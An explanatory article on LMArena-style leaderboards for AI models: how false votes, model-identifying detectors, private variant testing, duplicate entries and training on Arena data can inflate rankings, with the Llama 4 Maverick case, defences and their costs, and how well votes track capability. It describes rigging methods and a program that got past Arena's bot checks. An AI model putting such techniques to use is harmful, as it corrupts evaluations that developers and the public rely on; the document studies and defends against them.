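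These gains are probably too high, though. For each model, Fleisig and colleagues chose the language in which it ranked highest, including languages with as few as 20 battles, and then added copies of those battles. A model that had been lucky in 20 Croatian battles would stay equally lucky in thousands of copies, but not in thousands of new battles. In the researchers' own analysis, models whose best language had few battles tended to gain the most, which fits this explanation. The 45-place figure has the same weakness.

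A second version of the test is more convincing. It grouped prompts by whether they involved mathematics, creativity, complexity or specialist knowledge, and still produced gains of up to 14 places.

The main tests of false voting are also limited because they assume the attacker knows which models are competing. When Fleisig and colleagues separately tested whether they could recognize a model from its answers, at least 80% of their guesses were right for most models with downloadable weights, but only about 40–50% for OpenAI's models. Random guesses would have been right 25% of the time, because a quarter of the answers came from the model they were looking for.

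### Would it work on a larger leaderboard?

Adding 10,000 votes to 100,000 is a large intervention, but moving a model up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes, or under 2% of the total. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% of them would be over 100,000 votes. However, they tested only up to about twice the size of their dataset, and they built the larger versions by reusing the same votes.

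The leaderboard's total vote count is also a poor guide to how easily false votes could move a particular model's score, because a new model's score rests on its own few thousand votes. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon was in third place with 5,555 votes, 14 points behind the leader. Assuming its opponents were about as strong as it was and Arena's filters missed the false votes, roughly 230 false wins would have closed that gap. Gemini 4 Argon was only 7 points behind but had 27,193 votes, so it would have needed about 560.

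New models may also be easier to find, because Arena shows them more often. In October 2024, 20% of the answers Zhao and colleagues collected from Arena came from two Yi-Lightning models that were released two days later. The effect of false votes fades as honest ones accumulate, but a high rank attracts the most attention at launch.

### What the defences cost

Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost only about $440 if Arena had no defences, nearly all of it for building the detector. They describe the total cost as

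cost = accounts needed × price per account + battles × price per battle + cost of the detector

Arena had bot checks, limits on voting and a test for suspicious users before this research, and by January 2025 it was adding logins and further bot checks. Logins make accounts harder to create, and rate limits mean an attacker needs more of them. With a limit of 100 battles per account, for example, the 206,000 battles in the first simulation would take 2,060 accounts. Logins also inconvenience honest users, who may ask different questions when they are no longer anonymous.

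Arena could also reject repeated prompts. Huang and colleagues estimate that training a detector for each new prompt would cost an attacker about $2.20, which would bring the cost of those 206,000 battles to around $450,000. But the detectors built by Min and colleagues and by Cho and Kim also worked on prompts that were not in their training data, so an attacker might not need to train one for each prompt.

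**Filtering voters.** Huang and colleagues tested a filter that compares a person's votes with those expected from ordinary users. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever the promoted model was absent, but missed those who used the public ranking to imitate ordinary voters. Arena could expose the imitators by publishing slightly inaccurate scores, but this would make the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

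Min and colleagues found similar results. Suspending people who gave the same response many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. More sophisticated attackers could escape detection by mixing in some normal votes, without losing much of their effect.

In January 2026 LMArena began applying its filters for identity leaks and low-quality data more consistently and reported only minimal changes in the rankings. This suggests the votes the filters had missed were not distorting the order much. But the identity filter can't stop voters from recognizing a model by its style.

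Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes for models that were unlikely to win according to the existing scores. Even when they discarded every win by a model with less than a 30% chance, the attack raised its target model six or seven places. This filter would also remove genuine upsets. If a model should win 75% of its battles against a weaker one, the new votes left after filtering would show it winning all of them.

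An attacker saves effort by skipping battles that don't help, so Fleisig and colleagues suggest preventing people from viewing many battles without voting. But visitors with no opinion would then have to guess, which would add more careless votes.

Giving equal weight to groups of similar prompts would stop a large number of Hungarian questions from dominating the score. However, a language with 20 votes would then count as much as English, so a few false votes in that language could change the score substantially.

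**Changing the formula.** To make copies less useful, Fleisig and colleagues gave less weight to wins by low-ranked models. In their preferred version, a win by the first-ranked model has a weight of 1 and a win by the tenth has a weight of 0.325. With ten copies, the largest gain fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Even without an attack, the new formula reversed the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models.

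Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, propose a different mechanism to discourage developers from entering copies of their own models. They acknowledge that a developer could still get around a simple version by submitting copies one at a time until one ranks highly.

### Can any voting rule prevent rigging?

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences, gives little hope of a formula that no one can rig. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more candidates, voters can manipulate almost any rule that doesn't let one of them decide the outcome. A platform can still choose a rule that is harder to rig.

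*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for combining the results of many automated tests into one ranking. In its scenario, a developer cheats by training a model on some of the tests, which puts the model first on each of them. On a set of 24 tests covering 4,507 models, the developer of a typical model had to cheat on 22 tests to reach first place if the ranking used average win rates, but on only 13 if it used average scores.

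This is consistent with the finding that Arena is easy to manipulate, even though Arena's order also follows average win rates. Gordienko and colleagues assume that the developer can only raise its own model's results. A Borda count is vulnerable on Arena because cheats can change how other models compare with each other or add copies of models.

They also proved that finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to cheat on is NP-hard under a Borda count, so no known method solves every case quickly. This offers limited protection, because a cheater can use any plan that works, even if it takes more effort than necessary.

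### Has anyone rigged a live leaderboard?

None of these studies documents large-scale rigging of a live leaderboard. In a note published with Huang and colleagues' paper in January 2025, Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its ranking. The researchers simulated the main attacks described here, partly because they didn't want to corrupt the real scores.

The closest thing to a live test was a small one in October 2024, when Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 prompts to Arena and vote on the answers. The program got past the site's bot checks and voted only for ties, to avoid favouring any model. The site accepted the votes, but the filters that Arena applies before computing scores may have removed them.

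Arena's statement is therefore reassuring mainly about large, crude campaigns. A few hundred false votes from different people, mixed with sincere ones, would look much like ordinary disagreement and might be enough to change a newly listed model's rank.

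## How can developers raise a score without building a better model?

Developers can climb the ranking without false votes. They choose which version of a model to enter, how many versions to test and what to train on, and each choice can raise a score without improving the model that customers get.

### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Arena score of 1417, but that score belonged to an "experimental chat version". This version ranked second on Arena, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

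Testers soon noticed that they couldn't download the version that earned the score. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta had labelled this version as optimized for conversation, and that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions.

Arena responded on 8 April with a statement, which Willison reproduced, saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized. Arena also promised to test the downloadable version and update its rules, and it released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji. By 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd on the leaderboard, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*.

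With style control switched on, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth. Length and formatting therefore probably explain just a few of the 30 places between the two versions. The rest could come from tone and emoji, which style control didn't measure, or from answers that were better in substance.

Ranking 32nd doesn't mean the released model is bad. The Decoder pointed out that many models' scores were very close and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists the released model as 15th of 101 at launch on an index that combines many tests. But anyone who downloaded it because of the advertised score got a model that Arena's voters liked much less than the one that earned the score.

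Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 team had "used different models for different benchmarks", as quoted in Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. LeCun was leaving Meta at the time and had hardly been involved with its language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. In 2025, Meta's head of generative AI had denied a different accusation, that the company trained Llama 4 on test questions.

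### Testing many versions in private

Three weeks after the Maverick launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* drew attention to how many unreleased models developers were testing on Arena. The researchers combined records of 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 public models from 42 developers. To find the unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 more battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who their developers were.

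The researchers attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta, all from March, and ten to Google. Another 16 from Meta were on the vision leaderboard. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its developer. The researchers also couldn't see the variants' scores, so they couldn't tell whether the experimental Maverick was the best of the 27.

A developer could see how each variant scored, release the one it preferred and leave the others unpublished. The researchers found no academic labs doing this and concluded that LMArena had told only some developers about the option. LMArena replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

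In the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test several variants. The existing policy evidently hadn't made this clear, so the researchers' criticism had some merit even if Arena never refused anyone.

### How much luck is in the best score?

Suppose a developer enters 27 identical models under different codenames. Their measured scores will still differ by chance, and the highest will probably be too high. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected excess is

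luck in the best score = c × standard error

where c is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 draws, c is about 2.0. With a standard error of 5 points, the best variant will therefore look about 10 points better than it is.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger figures, but they are inconsistent. It says in its summary of findings that testing ten variants adds about 100 points, but in its description of the simulation that testing 20 adds about 50. The simulation drew the variants' strengths from a distribution, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen its spread arbitrarily and that the spread determines the result. The objection is sound, and neither figure measures what happens on Arena.

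Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points with 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes. That agrees with the formula, since c is about 2.25 for 50 variants and a standard error of 5 points is realistic for a few thousand votes. The gain matters near the top, because 11 points is more than the gap between the first two models in November 2026, although Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, calls the differences negligible.

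The researchers also privately tested two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B on Arena itself. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped. With intervals of about ±21 points, two identical models will differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so the gap was not unusual. The researchers are still right that a developer could have published the higher score and gained four places by luck.

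### What fresh votes can and can't remove

Luck in the test votes doesn't carry over to new ones. If Arena scored the released model only on votes cast after the choice, this bias would disappear at once. If it keeps the test votes in the fit, the bias shrinks more slowly:

remaining luck = original luck × test votes / (test votes + fresh votes)

An 11-point bias from 3,000 test votes falls to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1.1 points after 27,000. LMArena is right that the bias tends towards zero, but whether it does so "quickly" depends on how fast the model collects new votes and whether the test votes still count.

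Real variants also differ from one another. One may be more cheerful and another more concise, and voters may like one better. Suppose the variants' true Arena strengths have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measurement again has a standard error of 5. The best measured variant then owes part of its lead to luck and part to a real advantage with voters:

| Variants tested | Luck, if all are identical | Luck, if they differ | Real advantage with voters, if they differ |
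|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 2.6 points | 10.4 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.4 points | 13.8 points |
| 27 | 10.0 points | 4.5 points | 17.9 points |
| 50 | 11.2 points | 5.0 points | 20.1 points |

With 27 variants, new votes would remove the 4.5 points that came from luck but leave the other 17.9. The chosen model would still win about 52.6% of its battles against the developer's average variant.

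The second test on Arena may be an example. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error, about 34 points, so voters probably did prefer one version.

Arena sees no problem in this. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping to select the best model is "part of a benchmark's job". The votes don't record why people preferred a variant. If it gives clearer or more accurate answers, its users benefit and the higher score is deserved. If it only uses more emoji or flatters people more, the score rises because of qualities few customers would pay for.

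If two labs are equally good at building models, but one privately tests 27 variants and releases the best while the other submits its only candidate, the first will usually rank higher. The ranking correctly shows which released model voters prefer, but it is misleading as a comparison of the labs' technology.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complained that Arena's first response avoided this issue. Arena had written, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." A developer could still use the scores to choose which model to release, and earlier the same month the leaderboard had included a version of Maverick that Meta hadn't released. Willison wanted a footnote for each top model giving the number of variants tested and their scores, which would let readers distinguish a lab whose variants all did well from one that got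 a single high score in 27 attempts.

### Who gets the data?

Testing on Arena also gives developers data. A developer that hosts its own models receives every prompt Arena sends to them. If another company hosted the model, the developer could only use public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving its models, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

The researchers estimated each group's share of the data from the number of battles its models took part in. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Proprietary models together received 61.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 models with downloadable weights and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models.

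This imbalance is partly due to the number of proprietary models. Judging from the figures, there were 119, so the average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source one. These differences arose partly because so many open models were retired.

LMArena objected to an estimate that open-source models had only 8.8% of the data, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about labels. The researchers counted open-weight models separately from open-source ones, and the two shares add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

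Arena also showed some models far more often than others. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for a model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That may be a good reason, but the practice gives the leading labs more data about what voters ask and like.

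Developers can also collect more prompts by entering more variants. When the researchers went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A lab with 27 variants could collect far more.

### Training for the leaderboard

Developers can use this data to prepare for future battles. In the researchers' sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% including close rewordings. Because most prompts were new, memorizing answers would help only a little, but learning which kinds of answer win could help much more.

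The researchers tested this by giving three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion weights the same amount of further training. Data from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

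| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers conclude that Arena data mainly helps on Arena-like prompts. They think the experiment understates the effect, because they did not try to find the best mixture and large labs may have five to ten times as much data.

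LMArena replied that the experiment did not measure Arena scores. It used ArenaHard, a fixed list of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so a 112% gain there doesn't translate into a known number of Arena points. LMArena is right, although the researchers chose ArenaHard because its model rankings had closely matched Arena's.

The MMLU result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a short round of training on chats is unlikely to add knowledge of law or chemistry, even if it makes the model more useful to talk to. A better test would have people judge the three copies on prompts from outside Arena. If the copy trained on Arena data won there too, it would have learned to give better answers in general.

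Arena defended both this use of its data and private testing. If they help developers satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing", it said in a statement quoted by The Decoder. As with choosing between variants, the benefit depends on whether the qualities that win votes also make an answer good.

### Entering the same model more than once

A developer can also benefit from luck by publicly listing several near-identical models and advertising the best rank. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* studies this strategy. It differs from private testing because every copy stays on the leaderboard. It also works even if the Bradley–Terry model describes voters perfectly, whereas adding copies of a rival does not.

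Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, that developer has 5 of the 14 entries and a 36% chance of winning. The researchers call this the "lottery ticket" effect. Each copy is also a new competitor, which slightly changes every other model's score and could hurt the developer. This second effect shrinks as the numbers of models and votes grow.

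Their theorem gives conditions under which entering another copy of a model helps the developer. Developers may care about several leaderboards, such as those for open-weight or cheap models. Suppose a group of leaderboards accounts for at least a share ε of what a developer cares about, and one of the developer's models has at least a chance δ of winning each of them. Suppose also that, on each of these leaderboards, there is at least a chance δ that none of the developer's models wins. Then, for any fixed positive ε and δ, entering another copy of that model increases the developer's expected benefit if there are enough models and enough votes per pair.

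The condition excludes models that have no chance of winning and models that are certain to win. Fewer models meet it as votes accumulate, because it becomes clear which model is best unless two are exactly equal.

To estimate the effect, the researchers treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. They simulated votes with one to five extra copies of each model in turn, and recorded the best rank any copy achieved. On the expert, coding and multi-turn leaderboards, one extra copy raised some models by around eight places on average. These leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and the models that gained most had scores close to those of many other models. Gains on the main text leaderboard were much smaller.

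The best models gained almost nothing, since a model that never falls below third can rise by at most two places. Copying is more useful for moving up the crowded middle of the ranking than for taking first place. The simulation gives each new copy its own full set of votes, but a real site has a limited number of visitors, so copies would take votes from other models and make everyone's scores less precise.

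The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, asks each developer to rank its own models before seeing the results. A model's final score can't be higher than that of any model its developer placed above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies with a true score of 1500 and names copy 1 as the better one:

| Fitted score of copy 1 | Fitted score of copy 2 | Best score under the usual rule | Best score under You-Rank-We-Rank |
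|---|---|---|---|
| 1506 | 1494 | 1506 | 1506 |
| 1494 | 1506 | 1506 | 1494 |

If both outcomes are equally likely, the developer always gets 1506 under the usual rule. Under the new rule it averages 1500, the same as with a single entry, because it has to pick a winner before the draw. Arena wouldn't need to find out which models are copies, which would be hard when their weights are secret.

In the simulation, the rule removed nearly all the gains from copying and brought the ranking closer to the true order. This advantage held when developers made moderate mistakes in ranking their own models, but disappeared when the mistakes became numerous.

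Developers might also have a reason to lie about which of their models is better. Suppose a lab's secret model is slightly better than its open one, but the lab has a chance of winning only the open-weight leaderboard. If it honestly ranks the secret model first, an unlucky run of votes for that model could pull down the open model's score. One suggested fix is to apply the cap separately within each leaderboard, or only where two models' confidence intervals overlap. Neither version would stop a developer from testing variants that really differ and releasing the one voters like most.

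### Arena's rules for unreleased models

Arena (2026) had rules in place by 30 April that address the Maverick case. A developer that wants a score published shortly before general release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, publicly promise to make the model generally available within two weeks of the score's release, and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the developer breaks any of these rules, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. Under these rules, Meta would have had to release the experimental Maverick or lose its place. However, a developer could still release a version tuned for voters alongside the one it expects most customers to use.

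Arena tags models tested under a codename as preliminary to warn readers about luck in the test votes, but its policy does not specify whether those votes are still used to fit the ratings after release. The policy still lets developers test several variants, "subject to our system's constraints", and withdraw one before the test is finished. Once Arena begins testing a public model, however, it won't stop the test or withhold the score.

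Arena still shares the results of private tests only with the developer, which also gets conversation data to help improve its models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting each developer to a fixed number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal, so readers can't see how many attempts preceded a high score.

### Selling evaluations to the ranked labs

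Arena sells evaluations to the labs it ranks, including detailed analysis of people's votes, samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery times. It introduced the service as a way for customers to improve their models. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a report for investors, counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models and warns that even the appearance of bias could damage Arena's business.

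When LMArena became a business, it pledged that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". When it introduced the paid service, it promised to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", to keep important datasets public, and to offer flexible prices to non-profits and developers of open-weight models.

There is no public evidence that a payment has changed a score. Arena also has a strong reason not to allow it, since labs would have little use for a ranking that nobody trusted. Outsiders can check part of the process, because Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena left battles from private tests out of the datasets it released, so outsiders can't check those tests in the same way.

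A lab that pays for detailed feedback could gain an advantage even if Arena scores every model by the same rules. The lab can learn from the feedback what Arena's voters like and train its next model to score higher. A competitor that couldn't afford the feedback would have less help in preparing for the vote.

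## What do the rankings show about capability?

A vote records which of two answers to their own prompt a person preferred, usually after a short look. It is good evidence of capability if that person can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Someone who asks for a limerick can read both attempts in seconds, and someone who asks for a web page can open it and click the buttons. Few voters will check a twenty-page proof line by line, run code that takes an hour to set up, or look up a drug dose when both answers sound equally confident. Those who don't check have to vote on what they can see, such as clarity, detail and formatting.

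### How unnoticed errors shrink a gap

Suppose model X answers a share x of questions correctly and model Y a share y. When exactly one answer is right, the voter notices with probability q. Otherwise they pick at random. X's win rate is then

1/2 + q × (x − y) / 2

| Accuracy of X and Y | Chance the voter notices | X's win rate | X's lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 100% | 60% | 70 |
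| 90% and 70% | 20% | 52% | 14 |
| 30% and 10% | 100% | 60% | 70 |
| 98% and 96% | 100% | 51% | 7 |

If voters notice only a fifth of the errors, a much more accurate model's lead shrinks from 70 points to 14. Real voters may do worse than pick at random, because a wrong answer can be more persuasive than a correct one.

Easy questions also shrink the gap, as in the last row, even if voters check everything. This may be one reason weak models still win fairly often. An undated list from Arena gives text scores of 1506 for Claude Fable 5 and 1274 for Mistral Small, an open model from January 2025. Mistral Small costs $0.07 per million tokens and Fable 5 costs $40, but the formula still gives Mistral Small about a one-in-five chance of winning a battle between them.

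### Do experts agree with the crowd?

In a 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues compared crowd votes with expert judgments. Graduate students served as the experts and judged a sample of Arena battles again, using a search engine to check the facts. The crowd agreed with each expert in 72% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%.

But these battles matched GPT-4 Turbo with two much weaker models. If two people each prefer the stronger model 80% of the time and otherwise vote independently, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The test is therefore weak evidence that voters can judge individual answers, especially for models as close as today's leaders.

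Surge AI, which competes with Arena for AI developers' business, reported a much worse result. It disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it reviewed. In battles with a clear winner, it would disagree with about 50% of votes cast by coin toss, so if Surge is right, the votes contain almost no information about quality. That is hard to reconcile with Fradkin and colleagues' estimates of how strongly large errors reduce the votes an answer gets.

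Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, used experts as the voters. Their site lets clinicians compare two anonymous answers to their own medical questions. Between March and November 2025, 357 clinicians cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. They spent an average of 2.5 minutes on each comparison, with a median of 55 seconds. Wu and colleagues say Arena's visitors typically take a few seconds.

Clinicians explained 153 of their votes. About a third of the explanations mentioned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy and clinical validity, and about a tenth references and guidelines. Clinicians may still care at least as much about accuracy as about detail, because detail is a sensible reason to choose between two correct answers. The categories also overlap, since an answer that leaves out a necessary test is both less detailed and less valid.

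Some explanations drew on expertise. One clinician noted that a model had correctly identified a sign of Alzheimer's disease in an image of brain tissue, while the other model had described a structure that wasn't there, an error most Arena voters could not have caught.

The clinicians' ranking is hard to read as a ranking of medical ability. GPT-4o scored 122 points above o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, which implies it would win two thirds of their battles. GPT-4o may have been more useful, since most questions concerned treatment, paperwork or talking to patients, and only a third asked for medical knowledge of the kind exams test, or its answers may have been easier to like. Wu and colleagues did not compare the votes with known correct answers, and they warn that clinicians may also prefer answers that are persuasive but wrong.

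### Comparing votes with facts

In July 2026 Arena published a much larger check, covering about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. Arena extracted more than two million factual claims from the answers and had AI agents search the web to estimate the probability that each was true. About 87% of the claims in text answers were true.

Arena then held a second contest within each battle, with factual accuracy deciding the result:

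A's factuality result = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B)/T))

Here t is the average probability that an answer's claims are true. Arena set the constant T so that these results vary as much as human votes do. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results gives each language model a factuality score.

Models that voters liked tended to be only slightly more factual, and Arena concluded that voter preference and factuality are largely independent. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally rose or held steady as Arena gave factuality more weight, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, tenth on the text leaderboard in early September, fell a long way. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025, though voters had come to prefer newer ones.

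The link is weak partly because of how Arena scores factuality. An answer with no checkable claims ties with an answer whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. A model that avoids checkable claims will therefore do well on factuality and badly with voters. The check also covers only claims that someone can look up, so it doesn't test whether an argument is coherent or a program runs. And because Arena compared the models' overall scores, the result doesn't show how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers.

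Arena now offers an optional ranking that combines both measures. It chooses one score per model to minimize

(1 − w) × error in predicting votes + w × error in predicting factuality results

plus a small penalty on extreme scores. The default w is 25%. Votes still have most of the weight, because a model could avoid false claims by refusing to say anything useful.

In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested automated judges separately on preference and correctness. They used 16,038 Arena votes to test whether a judge could predict people's choices, and another set of 2,555 prompts with verifiable answers to test whether it could recognize a correct answer.

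### Equal scores, unequal work

Rankings from crowd votes broadly agree with tests that have right answers when the models vary widely in strength. For example, compar:IA's ranking has a 0.72 correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index. This agreement is much less useful for comparing models of similar strength. If a group of models spans only a quarter of the original range of scores, and the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation drops to about 0.25.

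The Remote Labor Index shows how much similarly ranked models can differ. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work, after comparing it with the professional's.

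The table compares results on the index with text scores from IT之家, using September scores in the second row and November scores in the others. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026) provides the project results, except those in the first row, which Anthropic published in November when it announced Fable 5.2.

| Models | Text scores | First model's expected win rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 1503 and 1506 | 49.6% | 41.3% and about 21% |
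| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 1507 and 1505 | 50.3% | 16.1% and 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1504 and 1482 | 53.2% | 16.1% and 8.3% |

Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as Opus 5.5, although voters had no clear preference between them. Arena tested Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, while Anthropic's completion figure is for high effort. If that difference matters at all, the contrast is probably larger than it appears.

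The second row is less reliable. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 worked in a newer setup, in which a second agent criticized their work and sent it back for improvement, while Opus 4.6 used Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8. The US export controls in June cut Fable 5's test short after 218 of 240 projects. Counting the remaining 22 as failures would lower its result to 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8. The timing means the test used the June release, whereas Arena's text score may also include votes on the version with the new safety classifier.

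Small differences in reliability can become large ones over a long project. Suppose a project has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 36% of such projects, and one that gets 96% right will complete 13%. On single questions, the same two models would be only 7 Arena points apart even if voters noticed every error.

This can't be the whole explanation, because projects that take people longer were not consistently harder for AI on the Remote Labor Index. Many projects also require skills that a chat barely tests, such as using 3D modelling software.

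Votes can reveal large differences between models when people can try the result. In early September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 1504 on the text leaderboard, 3 points below Fable 5. On the web development leaderboard, where voters see working pages, Fable 5.1 led Fable 5 by 133 points, 1762 to 1629, which implies a 68% win rate. Both leaderboards rely on votes, so the gaps differ because of the tasks and what voters can see.

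Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. On the text leaderboard in mid-November, Fable 5.1 was ninth and no OpenAI model was in the top ten.

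Fixed tests can mislead too. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that led Epoch's capabilities index. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computer Agent Arena* that fixed tests cover too few kinds of work and that their questions can leak into training data. They built a site where people compare two agents operating a computer, partly because results on fixed tests differed so much from what users experienced.

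### Why a score can't serve as a threshold

Only the gaps between Arena scores matter, so the scale has no natural zero. If all the models improved but their results against each other stayed the same, the gaps would not change. In the first table of this section, X leads Y by 70 points whether they answer 90% and 70% of questions correctly or 30% and 10%.

Showing that a model can carry out a particular dangerous task requires an absolute measure. Voters may split evenly between two models whether both fail at the task or both succeed, so the scores could be the same in either case. Anyone deciding whether to release the models would need to know whether they failed or succeeded.

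Choosing a cut-off score from past results wouldn't reliably identify the models that can do freelance projects either, at least on the text leaderboard. Opus 4.6, Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 had text scores within a few points of each other, but they completed 4%, 16%, about 21% and 41% of the projects. Some of that range reflects different agent software and budgets.

Entering human experts' answers in battles would provide a reference point. A model score equal to the experts' would mean that voters liked the model's answers as much as the experts' answers, but it wouldn't show that either were correct.

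### Scoring behaviour in Agent Arena

In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena to try to measure something closer to completed work. A visitor gives one agent a task and works with it, often over many turns. In one week the site handled 160,480 tasks, including writing code, looking things up and creating documents. Arena assigns the agent's main model at random and doesn't reveal the model's name, even afterwards.

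There are no battles and no Bradley–Terry fit. Arena measures several signals in each session and estimates how much each model changes them:

net improvement = average result with this model − average result across a baseline mix of models

The comparison is fair because random assignment gives every model similar users and tasks at any given time. Arena adjusts for how often it assigns each model, gives recent sessions more weight, and takes an unweighted average of the signals.

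The first version had five signals: whether users confirmed that the task was done, whether they praised or complained, whether the agent fixed mistakes when corrected, how quickly it recovered from failed commands, and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist. According to LMArena's changelog, two of them rewarded the wrong thing, and Arena redefined them in the autumn.

Until 30 September, Arena's steerability measure counted only what happened after a user corrected the agent. Suppose model P makes ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixes eight when corrected, while Q makes two and fixes one. P would score 80% and Q 50%, although Q made far fewer mistakes and left fewer unfixed. Arena now judges every turn it can, so getting things right the first time also counts.

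The signal for failed commands had a similar flaw, because an agent whose commands never failed got no credit. Since 12 October, the signal has measured failures per command, and a language model classifies each failure as the agent's fault or not. This changed many models' scores.

By 18 November the index averaged four signals and did not include the one for nonexistent tools. Claude Fable 5.2 led that month with a net improvement of 27.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 19.1%, according to IT之家. This ranking agrees more closely with the Remote Labor Index than the text leaderboard does.

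The index still has no fixed zero. Suppose users confirm success in 60% of a model's tasks and the average is 50%, so the model scores +10 points on that signal. If strong new models raise the average to 55%, its score falls to +5 although its work hasn't changed. Arena acknowledges that scores can move this way. In August, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at +12.19%. That score is not comparable with Fable 5.2's 27.4% because both the signals and the baseline have changed since then.

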